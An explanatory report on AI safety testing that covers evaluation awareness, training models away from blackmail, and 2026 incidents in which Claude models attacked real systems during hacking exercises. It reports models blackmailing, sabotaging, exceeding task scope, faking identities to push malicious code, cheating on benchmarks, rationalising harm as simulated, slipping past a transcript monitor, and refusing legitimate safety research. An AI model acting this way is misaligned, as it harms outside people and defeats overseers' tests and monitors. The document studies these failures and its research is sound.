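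An earlier version of Sonnet 4.5 mentioned tests less than the final version did, but it behaved worse when researchers suppressed its awareness of being tested, sometimes worse than Sonnet 4. Training apparently improved the model's behaviour in ways that didn't depend on recognising tests, while also making it better at recognising them or more willing to mention them.

Apollo Research, an outside nonprofit that tests models for deception, saw a related pattern in Sonnet 4.5 without intervening. The model clearly referred to being tested in 58% of cases, compared with 22% for Claude Opus 4.1. In at least some of the tests, it was more honest in runs where its reasoning showed more suspicion. Apollo could not rule out that this awareness partly explained the model's low rate of deception.

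The effect of suppressing a model's awareness of being tested also depends on the kind of misconduct. In longer audits with an automated auditor, suppression mainly made Sonnet 4.5 more willing to go along with harmful instructions or leading situations, but didn't make it pursue harmful goals of its own. *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of Anthropic's later report on Claude Mythos Preview, describes a similar result, in which suppression made the model cooperate more with misuse but had limited effects on deception and self-preservation. Claude Opus 4.7 seems to have been different, as a passage quoted in *I read all 232 pages of the Opus 4.7 system card* says that suppression increased its deception more than in other recent models. So a developer can't measure the effect once and apply it as a fixed correction to later models.

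All these interventions lower awareness, and most reveal worse behaviour, which suggests that tests understate the risk. Ahlqvist and colleagues instead made the scenes themselves more realistic, and their results were more mixed. The scores that judge models gave for concerning behaviour rose for Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, but fell for GPT-5.5.

The two scores moved in opposite directions for different reasons. Sonnet 4.6 tended to refuse when an audit announced the harm openly, but went along with the same kind of harm when a plausible colleague introduced it gradually during routine work. GPT-5.5's original score came largely from drastic acts that nobody requested, such as emailing a regulator. It took them after it found documented wrongdoing, received a blunt order to stand down and had no person to contact. The realistic audits never produced that combination,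 and GPT-5.5 raised its concerns inside the company instead. Its score may have fallen because the situation changed, whether or not the model ever suspected a test. If the combination is as rare in real offices as in the realistic audits, the standard audit overstated how often GPT-5.5 would act this way in real use.

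## What happens when a model is trained on the dangers it is tested on?

When a model misbehaves in a staged test, its developer can train it on similar scenes until the score improves. The model may then behave better in general, or only in scenes that resemble the test. Anthropic trained a Claude model on scenes much like those in its blackmail test, and misconduct fell on that test but not in separate audits. Training on ethical advice generalized better, although the training material was quite different from the test.

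### Learning the rule or the look of the cases

Suppose a developer writes 10,000 scenes in which an AI assistant learns that it will be shut down and finds a damaging secret in someone's email. The developer rewards the model for leaving the secret alone, hoping it will learn not to coerce people. But the model could instead learn to be careful only when a shutdown notice and a secret appear together. Both rules produce the same behaviour in all 10,000 scenes, so training with this reward doesn't favour either one. Similarly, the robot policies trained in Habitat learned to slide along walls, which worked only in the simulator.

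Testing the model on new scenes from the same source doesn't help, as the odds formula for alarms shows when applied to test results:

*odds that the model learned the rule, after the test = odds before the test × chance of this result if it learned the rule ÷ chance of this result if it learned the look*

If a model would pass 99% of the scenes whether it learned the rule or the look, even 1,000 passes leave the odds unchanged. Suppose someone else writes different scenes, in which a model that learned the rule would misbehave 2% of the time and one that learned the look would misbehave 20% of the time. Each clean run then multiplies the odds that the model learned the rule by 0.98 ÷ 0.80, or 1.225, and twenty independent clean runs multiply them by about 58.

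The model could also learn to recognise tests in general. *When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel* (2026) argues that a capable model can satisfy a fixed, recognisable test without adopting the safety aim behind it. Adding more scenes of the same kind may then leave the model failing only in situations that don't look like tests.

The position paper *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment* (2026) makes the stronger claim that training on behaviour can teach a model only a surface clue if its input doesn't show what the user intended or authorised. For example, deleting an account is right if the owner asked for it and wrong otherwise. If two training scenes look identical to the model but differ in what the owner wanted, training can't teach it to tell them apart. The argument is weaker when a scene states clearly what the model may do.

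### Anthropic's attempt to train away blackmail

Anthropic faced this problem after its Claude 4 models blackmailed people in the *Agentic Misalignment* scenarios. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes several kinds of training the company tried. The experiments mostly used Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5, or their base models. Both had finished pretraining, the initial training on large amounts of text, before Anthropic published the blackmail scenario, so their pretraining text couldn't have described it.

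The main test averaged the rate of misconduct across three traps, in which the model could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. The researchers had Claude generate tens of thousands of scenes with a similar structure, each giving the model a strong goal and an unethical way to achieve it. They then trained Sonnet 4 on responses in which the model did not act unethically.

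| Training data for Sonnet 4 | Amount of text | Misconduct on the three traps |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | None | 22% |
| Similar traps, with good behaviour | About 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar traps, with good behaviour and ethical reasoning | About 30 million tokens | About 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | About 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| Advice to users who face an ethical dilemma | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

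Training on about 10,000 examples of good behaviour in nearly the same situation removed less than a third of the misconduct. To get better examples, the researchers told the model to think carefully about honesty, rules and human oversight while it wrote its responses, then deleted that instruction before training. The model behaved well in both sets of examples, but explained why more often in the second.

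In the advice data, the user, not the model, faces the dilemma. In one example, a cybersecurity architect for a power grid asks whether automated defences should be able to act more widely without human approval. The model discusses the trade-offs and recommends that people with the relevant responsibilities decide. It has no tools, faces no threat to its own existence and has no opportunity to blackmail anyone.

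Kutasov and colleagues got different results on a separate test, an older version of Anthropic's automated alignment audit. Training on the similar traps didn't reduce misconduct on this test, even with the larger dataset. The model trained on advice showed the least misaligned behaviour overall. They call training on the traps risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much in general.

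Released models followed the same pattern. Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 are the only ones that Anthropic trained on these artificial traps. *Teaching Claude why*, Anthropic's shorter account of the work, reports that Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate was near zero but that it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations unlike its training. Practice on similar scenes and suspicion that it was being tested probably both contributed to Sonnet 4.5's near-perfect record in the blackmail-style scenarios. The two causes may be connected, since Sonnet 4.5 mentioned tests more often as its training went on, but this doesn't establish that the traps caused the increase.

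### Why the advice worked

The advice data looked different from the test, but it also had better answers, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of using unfamiliar situations. A Claude model reviewed each draft response against the relevant part of Anthropic's constitution, the document that sets out how Claude should behave, and rewrote the response to fit it more closely. Without that final rewriting, the trained model misbehaved in 19% of runs on the traps, almost as often as the original Sonnet 4, so the quality of the reasoning mattered a great deal.

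The advice was also less independent of the test than it looks. Its generator started from a summary of the behaviour that worried the researchers, which was a willingness to take extreme action to advance the model's own interests. The improvement on the traps is less surprising because the advice dealt with a similar moral problem in a different format, but this similarity doesn't account for the better result in the broader audit.

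Documents and fiction were less similar to the test. Kutasov and colleagues trained base models on generated documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs behaving admirably, then on ordinary chat transcripts. Training on a large set that emphasized stories cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. Adding about 12,000 stories to the other documents reduced misconduct on the traps by a factor of 1.3 to 3, even though the stories weren't specifically about blackmail or similar traps. The researchers don't know which features of the stories matter. They tried to portray AIs with good psychological health, but stories about any AI that is kind and ethical might work just as well.

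They also checked whether later training would erase the benefit. They used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for good results, to train four versions of a small Claude model, three of which had been trained on the constitutional documents. The versions that behaved better at the start continued to behave better than the others throughout, both on the traps and in a lighter version of the audit.

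Kutasov and colleagues think the original failure came from gaps in safety training. Nearly all of Claude 4's training on harmless behaviour consisted of chats without tools, while in the blackmail scenario the model could act by itself. They suggest that in an unfamiliar scene, the model falls back on what it learned in pretraining about how an AI in a dramatic story would act. Consistent with this, Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often in a research-sabotage scene when the AI had a name other than Claude. The name should make no difference if the model has learned a general rule against sabotage.

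The researchers also added tool descriptions and more varied background instructions to chat exercises, while leaving the users' requests unchanged. With these changes, the model improved slightly faster on the traps, even though the tools were useless for those requests. One possible reason is that the model no longer took the presence of tools as a sign of a situation outside its safety training.

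Even so, developers struggle to make good behaviour carry over to new situations. Lindsey (2026), writing for the Anthropic team that studies models' internal workings, says in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is a researcher's overall judgement rather than a measured rate, but it comes from the same company as the encouraging results of Kutasov and colleagues, seven months later.

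### Excuses learned in flawed exercises

Ordinary training exercises can also teach a model how to treat staged situations, even if nobody designed them to teach it about danger. Many of these exercises use mock websites or applications. After Claude models broke into real systems during cybersecurity tests, Anthropic searched its training runs for a possible cause and published the results in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

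In about 0.025% of Claude Mythos 5's training episodes, or one in 4,000, the model excused a reckless, dishonest or destructive act because the website or application was fake. Most of these cases came from a group of tasks in which the model operates a computer through its graphical interface. Flaws in some tasks had made the intended solution unavailable, so the model tried other ways to finish, such as inventing data, guessing many passwords, resetting other accounts' passwords and bypassing logins. In one episode, it bought a ticket with a colleague's credit card and reasoned that this was fine in a sandbox, an isolated test environment.

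The model was right that the websites were fake. But Anthropic suggests that a model trained mainly in simulations may come to assume it is in one whenever it is unsure. It may also learn that harmful acts are acceptable in simulations, which is dangerous if it mistakes a real system for a simulated one.

The scan doesn't show that this happened. In the kinds of task where the excuse occurred, its frequency fell from about 0.65% early in Mythos 5's training to 0.14% late in training. If the exercises had consistently rewarded the behaviour, it should have become more common. Claude Opus 5 gave the excuse more often than Mythos 5 late in training, at 0.21%, yet it took harmful actions less often when Anthropic simulated the incidents. The scan also counted only episodes in which the model stated the excuse in its reasoning, so it would have missed any in which the model relied on the excuse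 without stating it. Anthropic found no definitive root cause for the incidents.

Anthropic did find evidence that missing safety exercises contributed. It had built these exercises from ordinary tasks by adding a legitimate obstacle that made them impossible, and it rewarded the model only for accepting failure. It trained one version of Mythos 5 with early exercises and another without them. Employees found the version without them much more usable, and Anthropic released it after alignment tests showed only a small decline.

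In a later experiment, Anthropic resumed training from a midpoint in Mythos 5's training, using a wider set of safety exercises. It then scored how severely the model twisted evidence or rules to justify its actions, from 1 (best) to 10, in 12 scenarios written to provoke this. The average was 5.2 at the midpoint, 2.8 after the additional exercises and 4.1 in the released Mythos 5. Anthropic now considers removing the exercises a mistake. However, it designed both the exercises and the scenarios, so a similar improvement on an outsider's test would be stronger evidence.

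### Tests built by other people

To check whether a model has learned more than how to pass the test, developers need scenarios written by people who had no part in the training, with tools and judges that the training didn't use. They also need a comparison model that received the same amount of training without the safety data, since more training of any kind may change the result.

A test that holds out only part of the training process can't rule out every other explanation for a good score. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026) describes agents trained on scores from one judge model, either GPT-5 mini or Qwen 3 32B, and then graded by the other on 72 tasks kept out of training. Switching judges guards against agents that have only learned to score well with one judge. But the training and test tasks came from the same collection, so an agent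 could still score better by learning their style.

OpenAI used a much wider range of tests. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) generated conversations that called for traits such as honesty, fairness and openness to correction. They replaced 5% of a model's usual reinforcement learning data with these conversations and compared the resulting model with one that had the same amount of ordinary training.

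| Test | Average gain, in percentage points | Tests improved |
|---|---|---|
| The researchers' own test of the traits | 20.1 | 1 of 1 |
| All independently built tests | 9.1 | 44 of 53 |
| Those that used data from real use | 3.6 | 14 of 16 |

The gain on independently built tests suggests that the model learned more than the surface features of the training conversations. In another experiment, the researchers used only health conversations for the 5%, and the model improved on 17 of 19 tests unrelated to health. When they kept the original conversations but rewarded general helpfulness instead of the traits, they found no significant improvement, so the reward mattered, not just exposure to difficult situations.

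The smaller gain on data from real use is less encouraging. Of the 53 tests, 16 used such data. The average gain on the other 37 works out to about 11.5 points, more than three times as large. The tests measure different things on different scales, so this comparison can't show how much of the benefit disappears in use. Jagadeesh and colleagues acknowledge that the model may have behaved better partly because it recognised tests. Refusals also rose, from 13.2% to 23.9% on the alignment tests and from 1.5% to 2.7% in everyday chats. When the researchers counted only questions that both models answered, the model still improved on 19 of 20 tests.

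Models that recognize tests are a problem even when the test scenarios differ from the training data. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, Schoen and colleagues (2025) trained OpenAI models to reason about written rules against covert action. Across 26 evaluations unlike the training data, o3's rate of covert action fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the models also mentioned being tested more often after training. When the researchers altered the models' written reasoning, covert action fell if the change made the models aware of a test and rose if it made them unaware. The researchers therefore couldn't rule out that this awareness caused part of the drop after training.

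A held-out test also loses its value if developers use it repeatedly to choose their training data. Suppose they try 20 useless datasets, each with a 5% chance of appearing to help by luck. The chance that at least one appears to help is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Developers therefore need a final test that they did not use to make those choices. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, where they could also test unfinished versions of a model and check whether training rewards it for exploiting flawed tasks.

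Having outsiders write the tests isn't enough if they write the same kind of trap as everyone else. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a tentative example from an outside benchmark that tempts models to cheat. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5.5, the next-best model. On one trap where Fable 5.2 did cheat, adding a line that called the task a benchmark of agent behaviour cut its cheating rate from 34% to 7%. The same line cut Fable 5.1's rate only from 57% to 53%.

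peralice then gave Fable 5.2 an ordinary programming task whose scoring happened to have exploitable flaws, and it cheated. One task can't establish a rate, and nobody has shown that training on traps caused the difference. But a held-out test made up entirely of traps could miss this behaviour, so it should also include ordinary work in which cheating happens to be possible.

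## What did the 2026 cybersecurity test incidents show about simulated and real targets?

In 2026, Claude models that were supposed to hack simulated targets attacked real companies and people instead. Researchers later put the same models through simulated copies of the incidents, so their behavior in real and simulated events can be compared. The models misbehaved in the copies too, but at rates that varied widely between copies. Claude Opus 5 took severely harmful action in 31% of runs in one copy and tried to deliver malicious code in 1% of runs in another. The incidents also showed that a model's statements about whether a target is real are a poor guide to whether it will attack.

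### Exercises that reached the real internet

All the incidents happened during capture-the-flag exercises, a standard test of hacking ability. The model gets a fictional story and a target machine, and has to break into the machine and retrieve a hidden piece of text, the flag. Testers switch off the filters that normally block hacking to measure what the model can do.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that a search of 141,006 test runs found six in which Claude had broken into real organisations' systems. The models were told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. Anthropic later found a seventh run, and the seven make up four incidents. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

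| Model | How it came to leave the exercise | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | It planned to reach its target through a public software library | Published a malicious package, which 15 outside systems installed, and entered a security company's database |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | A real company had nearly the same name as the fictional target | Took user records and, in one run, deleted an account |
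| Internal research model | Its target machine shut down partway through | Broke into an unrelated company, then stopped when it recognised the company's name |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | It had accidentally cut off its own target | Broke into an outsider's machine and read one person's personal information |

In the last three incidents, the model turned to real systems after failing to get the flag from the target it was given. The early version of Opus 4.6 tried to give up eight times, but a fault in the test software kept the exercise running.

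The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had a separate incident in July, during an exercise in which it had deliberately given the models internet access. Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) reports that the institute reviewed 122 runs and found action against real people or organisations in ten. In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. The attempt failed, and the institute found no evidence of real-world harm. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned action affecting real people or organisations in nine of its 43 runs. Anthropic called the model's conduct towards the maintainer "a severe form of dishonesty".

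### Why Anthropic changed its explanation

In July, Anthropic said that its models had attacked real systems because they believed, "arguably reasonably", that everything they could reach was part of a simulation. It called the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. Its explanation relied on the models' written reasoning. Mythos 5, for example, had noted that publishing the package on the real internet would be wrong, then convinced itself that the internet was fake, partly because the systems showed the year as 2026, which was the correct year.

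The institute was more cautious about its own incident. Its researchers said in August that they didn't yet know how far the agent had believed it was in a fictional test, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026).

By September, Anthropic had revised its explanation and attributed the incidents to two forms of misalignment. One was biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence selectively to justify what it is doing. The other was recklessness, in which it keeps pursuing a task even when this could cause harm. The company said it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude said.

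Several experiments led to this revision. In one, the researchers took the tool results Mythos 5 had received during the incident and showed them one at a time to fresh copies of the model. The copies judged 79% of them to come from real systems. During the incident, Mythos 5 had clearly treated such evidence as real only three times, or about 1% of the time. It had described the evidence as part of the simulation 72% of the time and otherwise ignored the question. The comparison is a little unfair, because the researchers asked the copies directly and nobody had asked the original. But Mythos 5 probably didn't lack the ability to recognize real systems, since the same model could usually do so when it had no attack under way.

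The researchers also paused the transcript at many points and asked Mythos 5 whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after the model committed to its plan, up to about 88% of its answers acknowledged this possibility. Fewer than 200 actions later, the figure was about 15%, and it was near zero when the model published the package. It rose to about 40% after the software condensed the record of the model's work into a summary. This rise is hard to explain by new evidence, and suggests that the model's own accumulated reasoning had sustained its belief that its actions would not affect real systems.

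If Mythos 5 attacked because it believed it was in a simulation, weakening that belief should have made the attack less common. The researchers tested this by replaying the moment before the model committed to its plan, with added signs that the internet was real. The share of replays in which the model's output mentioned that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which the model went ahead stayed at about 45%.

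When the latest output included a line stating that the host was live on the public internet, Mythos 5 never proceeded with the upload by its original route, although in 22% of replays it searched for a simulated way to do it. Its belief about whether the target was real therefore affected its behavior, but it apparently had to be nearly certain before it would stop, whereas a careful person would stop on a reasonable suspicion.

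Anthropic also looked for signs of hidden doubt in the model's activations. In 44 of the 234 actions where Mythos 5 called its surroundings simulated, a tool that translates activations into text produced text describing those surroundings as real. The tool's output is sometimes made up, and Anthropic treats this result as weak evidence.

The replays also make the research model's case look worse. In July, Anthropic had cited the model's decision to stop as a reason for cautious optimism about newer models. But the model backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of replays of that moment. It might still have stopped eventually, but the original run was probably lucky. In another experiment, when the researchers told the model it could end a broken task without penalty, it gave up within four turns of losing its target in every replay. A working way to end the task might therefore have prevented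 the incident.

Nearly all this evidence comes from Anthropic, the company whose models misbehaved. METR, an independent evaluator, agreed in September to investigate the four incidents, with access to the transcripts and Anthropic's staff for an initial eight weeks.

### Evidence that a target is real, and orders to leave it alone

The Opus 4.7 incident doesn't fit the July explanation, because that model didn't think its target was simulated. When researchers paused the attack and asked, it said 89% of the time that the company was real. It also said 75% of the time that it had permission to access the company's system, mostly on the grounds that the site was reachable and shared a name with the fictional target. When they then asked who had given that permission, it admitted every time that it had none.

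Anthropic replayed the attack with different information added to the transcript.

| What the researchers added | Only read pages or data | Changed data, scanned the site or tried to get past a login | Any action against the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 48% | 21% | 69% |
| A record showing that the company was years old | 50% | 17% | 67% |
| A notice from the site forbidding access | 21% | 2% | 23% |
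| An operator's message forbidding access | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The percentages are consistent with 48 replays of each version. If there were 48, the upper bound on the last rate is about 6% by the rule of three.

The company record was unlikely to change anything, since Opus 4.7 already took the company to be real. But the experiment shows why a more realistic test can still miss misconduct. The original prompts didn't say which systems the model could attack. A careful tester might have copied every other detail of the incident but added a clear prohibition, and would then have found no misconduct. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) now asks outside testers to write boundaries as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", instead of as claims about the environment.

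Instructions also become less effective as a model takes more turns. The researchers inserted a reminder into Mythos 5's transcript that only the systems named in its task were in scope. The model stopped 90% of the time when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but 40% of the time when it had taken three turns since then. Each of the three incidents that Anthropic studied in depth involved more than 1,300 actions, so a test that lasts a few turns could greatly overstate how well a model obeys a prohibition over a long task.

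### What Mythos 5 said about its target and what it did

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, examined the institute's incident in a similar way. They started from the point at which Mythos 5 was about to submit malicious code to the maintainer's project. During long tasks like this one, software periodically has the model summarise its work so far and continue from the summary. The experiment changed that summary:

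1. Replace misleading words, such as "personas" for the people involved.
2. Add up to 16 clarifications, for example that the maintainer's account was older than the exercise, that the maintainer was not an authorised target, and that an attack would affect real people.
3. Let the model continue for up to 50 turns, while another model invents the results of its actions, so that nothing reaches the internet.
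4. Separately, ask the model whether the attack is in scope and whether it would harm a real person.

With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 said more often than not that the attack was out of scope and would harm a real person, but its behaviour didn't change. Even with all 16 clarifications, it continued the attack in all 25 runs. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it continued in three of 25 runs.

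Both investigations found that an explicit prohibition was far more effective than evidence about who the target was. They differ on how Mythos 5 responds to plain facts, since a single line about a live host stopped the upload in Anthropic's replay. This may be because Anthropic put its line in the most recent output, while the clarifications in Järviniemi and colleagues' study were scattered through a long summary. Their broad definition of continuing, which includes preparing another attack, may also have contributed to the difference.

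Other models showed the same inconsistency to a lesser extent. Claude Opus 4.8, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, along with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5, often continued in conditions where they said, when asked, that a real person would be harmed. Claude Opus 5.5 never continued. The result depends somewhat on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the inconsistency was clear only in Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5. Still, an evaluator who relied on interviews would have concluded that Mythos 5 understood the limits of its task and would respect them.

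Mythos 5 often gave poor arguments that the maintainer was simulated. For example, it inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for Claude, although many human programmers keep such a file. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of invalid argument like this, all supporting the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. Honest mistakes should sometimes support the opposite conclusion. Less capable Claude models made fewer of these errors than Mythos 5, so lack of ability is again an unlikely cause.

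As the attack went on, Mythos 5 wrote more often that the maintainer was simulated. The researchers had Opus 5 review the tool results from 25 of these runs. It found evidence against a link between the maintainer and the exercise in 18 runs and evidence for a link in only one.

### Two sets of simulated scenarios

A replay starts from a transcript in which a model has already misbehaved, so it can't show how often a model would reach that point. To estimate this, both organisations built new exercises with Petri, the automated auditor. Anthropic designed exercises with no solution within the permitted scope and counted runs with at least one severely harmful act, such as faking an identity, deceiving a person or breaking into an outsider's system. The institute generated 100 scenarios and counted runs in which the model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider.

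| Model | Anthropic: severely harmful act | Järviniemi and colleagues: tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason given for not attacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | Not tested | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Not tested | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
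| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | Not tested | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | Not tested | 0% | Practical obstacles |

The last column, from the institute's test, makes some of the low scores less reassuring. GPT-5.5 never delivered an attack, mainly because it expected the attack to fail. OpenAI's later, more capable models attacked in 7% and 32% of runs. A model can therefore score well on a test of willingness merely because it lacks the skill to attack.

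In both tests, Mythos 5 was the worst of the shared models and Opus 4.8 the second worst, but the rates differed much more than the rankings. The rate for Mythos 5.1 was about 100 times as high in Anthropic's test as in the institute's. Some of the difference comes from what each test counted. For instance, Opus 4.8 created a fake identity in 27% of the institute's runs, which would have counted as severe harm in Anthropic's test. Anthropic's auditor also tried to draw out misconduct, which probably raised its rates. As with the best robot simulators, the ranking seems more trustworthy than the numbers.

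Even which model declines more often can change with the situation. In single-turn replays of the real incidents, Opus 5 always declined to take the next step in Mythos 5's attack, but almost never declined in the research model's. Mythos 5 declined 23% of the time in its own transcript and 38% in the research model's.

### Why the simulated rates are hard to interpret

Models that concluded they were in a simulation in these scenarios were right. In every run with severe harm in Anthropic's exercises, the model said that some part of the scene was fake. Mythos 5 treated the whole environment as simulated in 76% of its harmful runs. In the other 24%, it accepted that the systems were real but said that the people were bots or actors. A model that attacks only things it correctly identifies as fake might be harmless outside the test, but these scores can't distinguish it from one that would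 attack anything.

The incidents weaken that defence, because the models also described real targets as simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues add that OpenAI found simulation awareness in 0.76% of its internal traffic, where the work was real. They recommend that evaluators count misconduct as important evidence of misalignment even when the model describes its surroundings as simulated. Treating such misconduct as a warning sign is sensible, but the 82% and 60% figures still don't estimate what a model would do to real targets.

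GPT-6 Astra's result is the hardest to interpret. In 89% of runs, its output described the results of its own actions as fabricated, so its 32% figure might overstate what it would do on a live network. Its attacks still broke the rules of the exercise.

The newer Claude models seldom or never attacked, but this may be because they recognised the test. Mythos 5 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in only 2% of the institute's runs, while the newer models raised this possibility far more often. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't say whether the newer models are better aligned or better at recognising a test. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether test recognition or improved training explains the difference. Anthropic's experiment with extra safety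 exercises supports the training explanation, but Anthropic measured the improvement in simulated scenarios too, so awareness of the test could have affected that result.

Nobody knows how often a model in ordinary use simultaneously faces an impossible task, an open route to outsiders' systems and unclear permission. Comparing the live and simulated runs gives a rough idea of how much this matters. Mythos 5 took unsanctioned action in nine of the institute's 43 live runs, or 21%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 10% to 36%. In the simulated scenarios, it tried to deliver malicious code, a narrower category of behavior, in 60% of runs. One likely reason for the higher rate is that each simulated run began with a summary of failed attempts, so the model was already stuck. In a live run, it might have solved the exercise or still had legitimate options to try.

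The six runs Anthropic first found were about one in 23,500 of those it searched. Most of the others presumably gave the model no comparable opportunity. All the runs it searched were tests, mostly hacking exercises. Anthropic thinks this misconduct is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has told Claude to attack anything and the usual filters are on.

### Why earlier tests gave no warning

Anthropic's pre-release audit of Mythos 5 missed a large difference between that model and Opus 4.8. The audit report described the two models' behaviour in tests as roughly comparable. In the scenarios built after the incidents, Mythos 5 did severe harm about twice as often as Opus 4.8 in Anthropic's version and delivered attacks more than seven times as often in the institute's.

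Anthropic's audits missed the difference because, the company says, it had never tested a hacking exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no solution within its scope. The company is also adding runs of thousands of turns, tasks that are impossible as written, and groups of agents, all of which its audits had not modeled adequately.

Earlier tests had found milder versions of the same tendencies. Claude Fable 5 had reasoned its way into price-fixing in a business exercise, despite previously calling it unethical, and Claude Mythos Preview had searched a system for users' credentials. So the tests had revealed this kind of behaviour, but not how far a model would take it over a day or more of work.

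A monitor that checks transcripts for signs of sabotage or extreme recklessness would also have missed the worst incident. Anthropic later ran it on Mythos 5's transcript, which was a rare chance to test a monitor on misconduct that nobody had staged. The monitor flagged only about 1% of the actions, because the model's reasoning led it to treat the environment as simulated. With the reasoning removed, it flagged about 50%.

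Staged tests can give a warning once testers know what to stage. AISI ran its new scenarios on GPT-6 Astra before OpenAI released it. *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that the model attacked outsiders more often than its two predecessors. Anthropic also built a simplified copy of another incident, in which OpenAI's models escaped a test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. None of Anthropic's eight production models carried out the attack, but a Claude model it had deliberately trained on exploitable tasks did so in 38% of runs. The copy can therefore elicit the attack from a model inclined to it, but this doesn't establish that the production models would behave well on the real internet.

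Evaluators are unlikely to deliberately repeat the comparison with live targets. AISI had given the models it tested internet access so they would have the same tools as a real attacker, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). It has since tightened control of that access and begun to monitor tests as they run.

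## Can tests be brought close enough to real use to predict it?

Evaluators can bring tests closer to real use by inventing more convincing scenes or by replaying real conversations with a new model. Invented scenes have become more realistic, but recent models can still usually tell them from real use. Replayed conversations are much harder to recognise as tests, and OpenAI has used them to forecast how often a model will misbehave after release. Its typical forecast was within a factor of 1.5 of the real rate, but a few were far off. The method also can't predict misconduct too rare to appear in the replayed conversations.

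### More realistic invented tests

In a standard Petri audit, the auditor invents the tested model's tools, and some of them make misconduct suspiciously easy. In April 2026, Souly and colleagues described a simulated workplace based on Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. They intercepted the requests that Claude Code sends to Anthropic's servers and gave the tested model similar tools and instructions.

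They compared the simulated workplace with transcripts of their own colleagues using Claude Code. A language model summarised each real task, and the auditor staged the same task in the simulated workplace. Each tested model then saw both transcripts and had to pick the one from the test. Because the tasks matched, only the invented users and tool results could reveal which transcript was the test, so the models' low accuracy (62% at best) suggests that the simulated workplace was convincing. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also judged the sabotage scenarios less test-like than standard Petri audits 74% of the time.

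Sonnet 4.5 often refused to help with safety research in these scenarios, and it also refused twice in real work. It refused the researchers' request to format some text describing the tests, and it initially refused to help another researcher alter transcripts to make models say they were in real use. These two refusals are only anecdotes, but few studies report the same behaviour in both settings.

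In September 2026, Ahlqvist and colleagues introduced two further techniques. Critique refinement uses copies of the tested model to improve the test:

1. The auditor drafts its next action, such as a message from the user or the output of a command.
2. A copy of the tested model explains what would make the draft look more like real use.
3. The auditor rewrites the draft.
4. Another copy compares the two versions and keeps the more realistic one.

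In the main experiment, four drafts of every action each went through two rounds of this, and the survivors then competed in a knockout.

Their other technique, a deployment-imitating harness, runs the tested model inside the real Claude Code or a competing program and intercepts the traffic. The model therefore receives the program's actual instructions, tool definitions and automatic reminders, and the auditor invents the rest.

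A copy of the tested model measured the gains by comparing each audit with a real transcript and choosing the more realistic one. If it couldn't tell them apart, it would choose the audit 50% of the time.

| Tested model | All audits: standard → critique refinement | Coding audits: standard → real harness |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% → 26% | 9% → 21% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% → 23% | 1% → 3% |
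| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% → 7% | 2% → 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% → 6% | 0.1% → 3% |

Even after critique refinement, every model picked out the real transcript about three quarters of the time or more. In coding audits, using both techniques together worked better than using either alone, but GPT-5.5 still chose the audit as the real transcript only 9% of the time. Some of the gain from critique refinement may not carry over to other judges, because the same model criticised the drafts, chose between them and scored the result.

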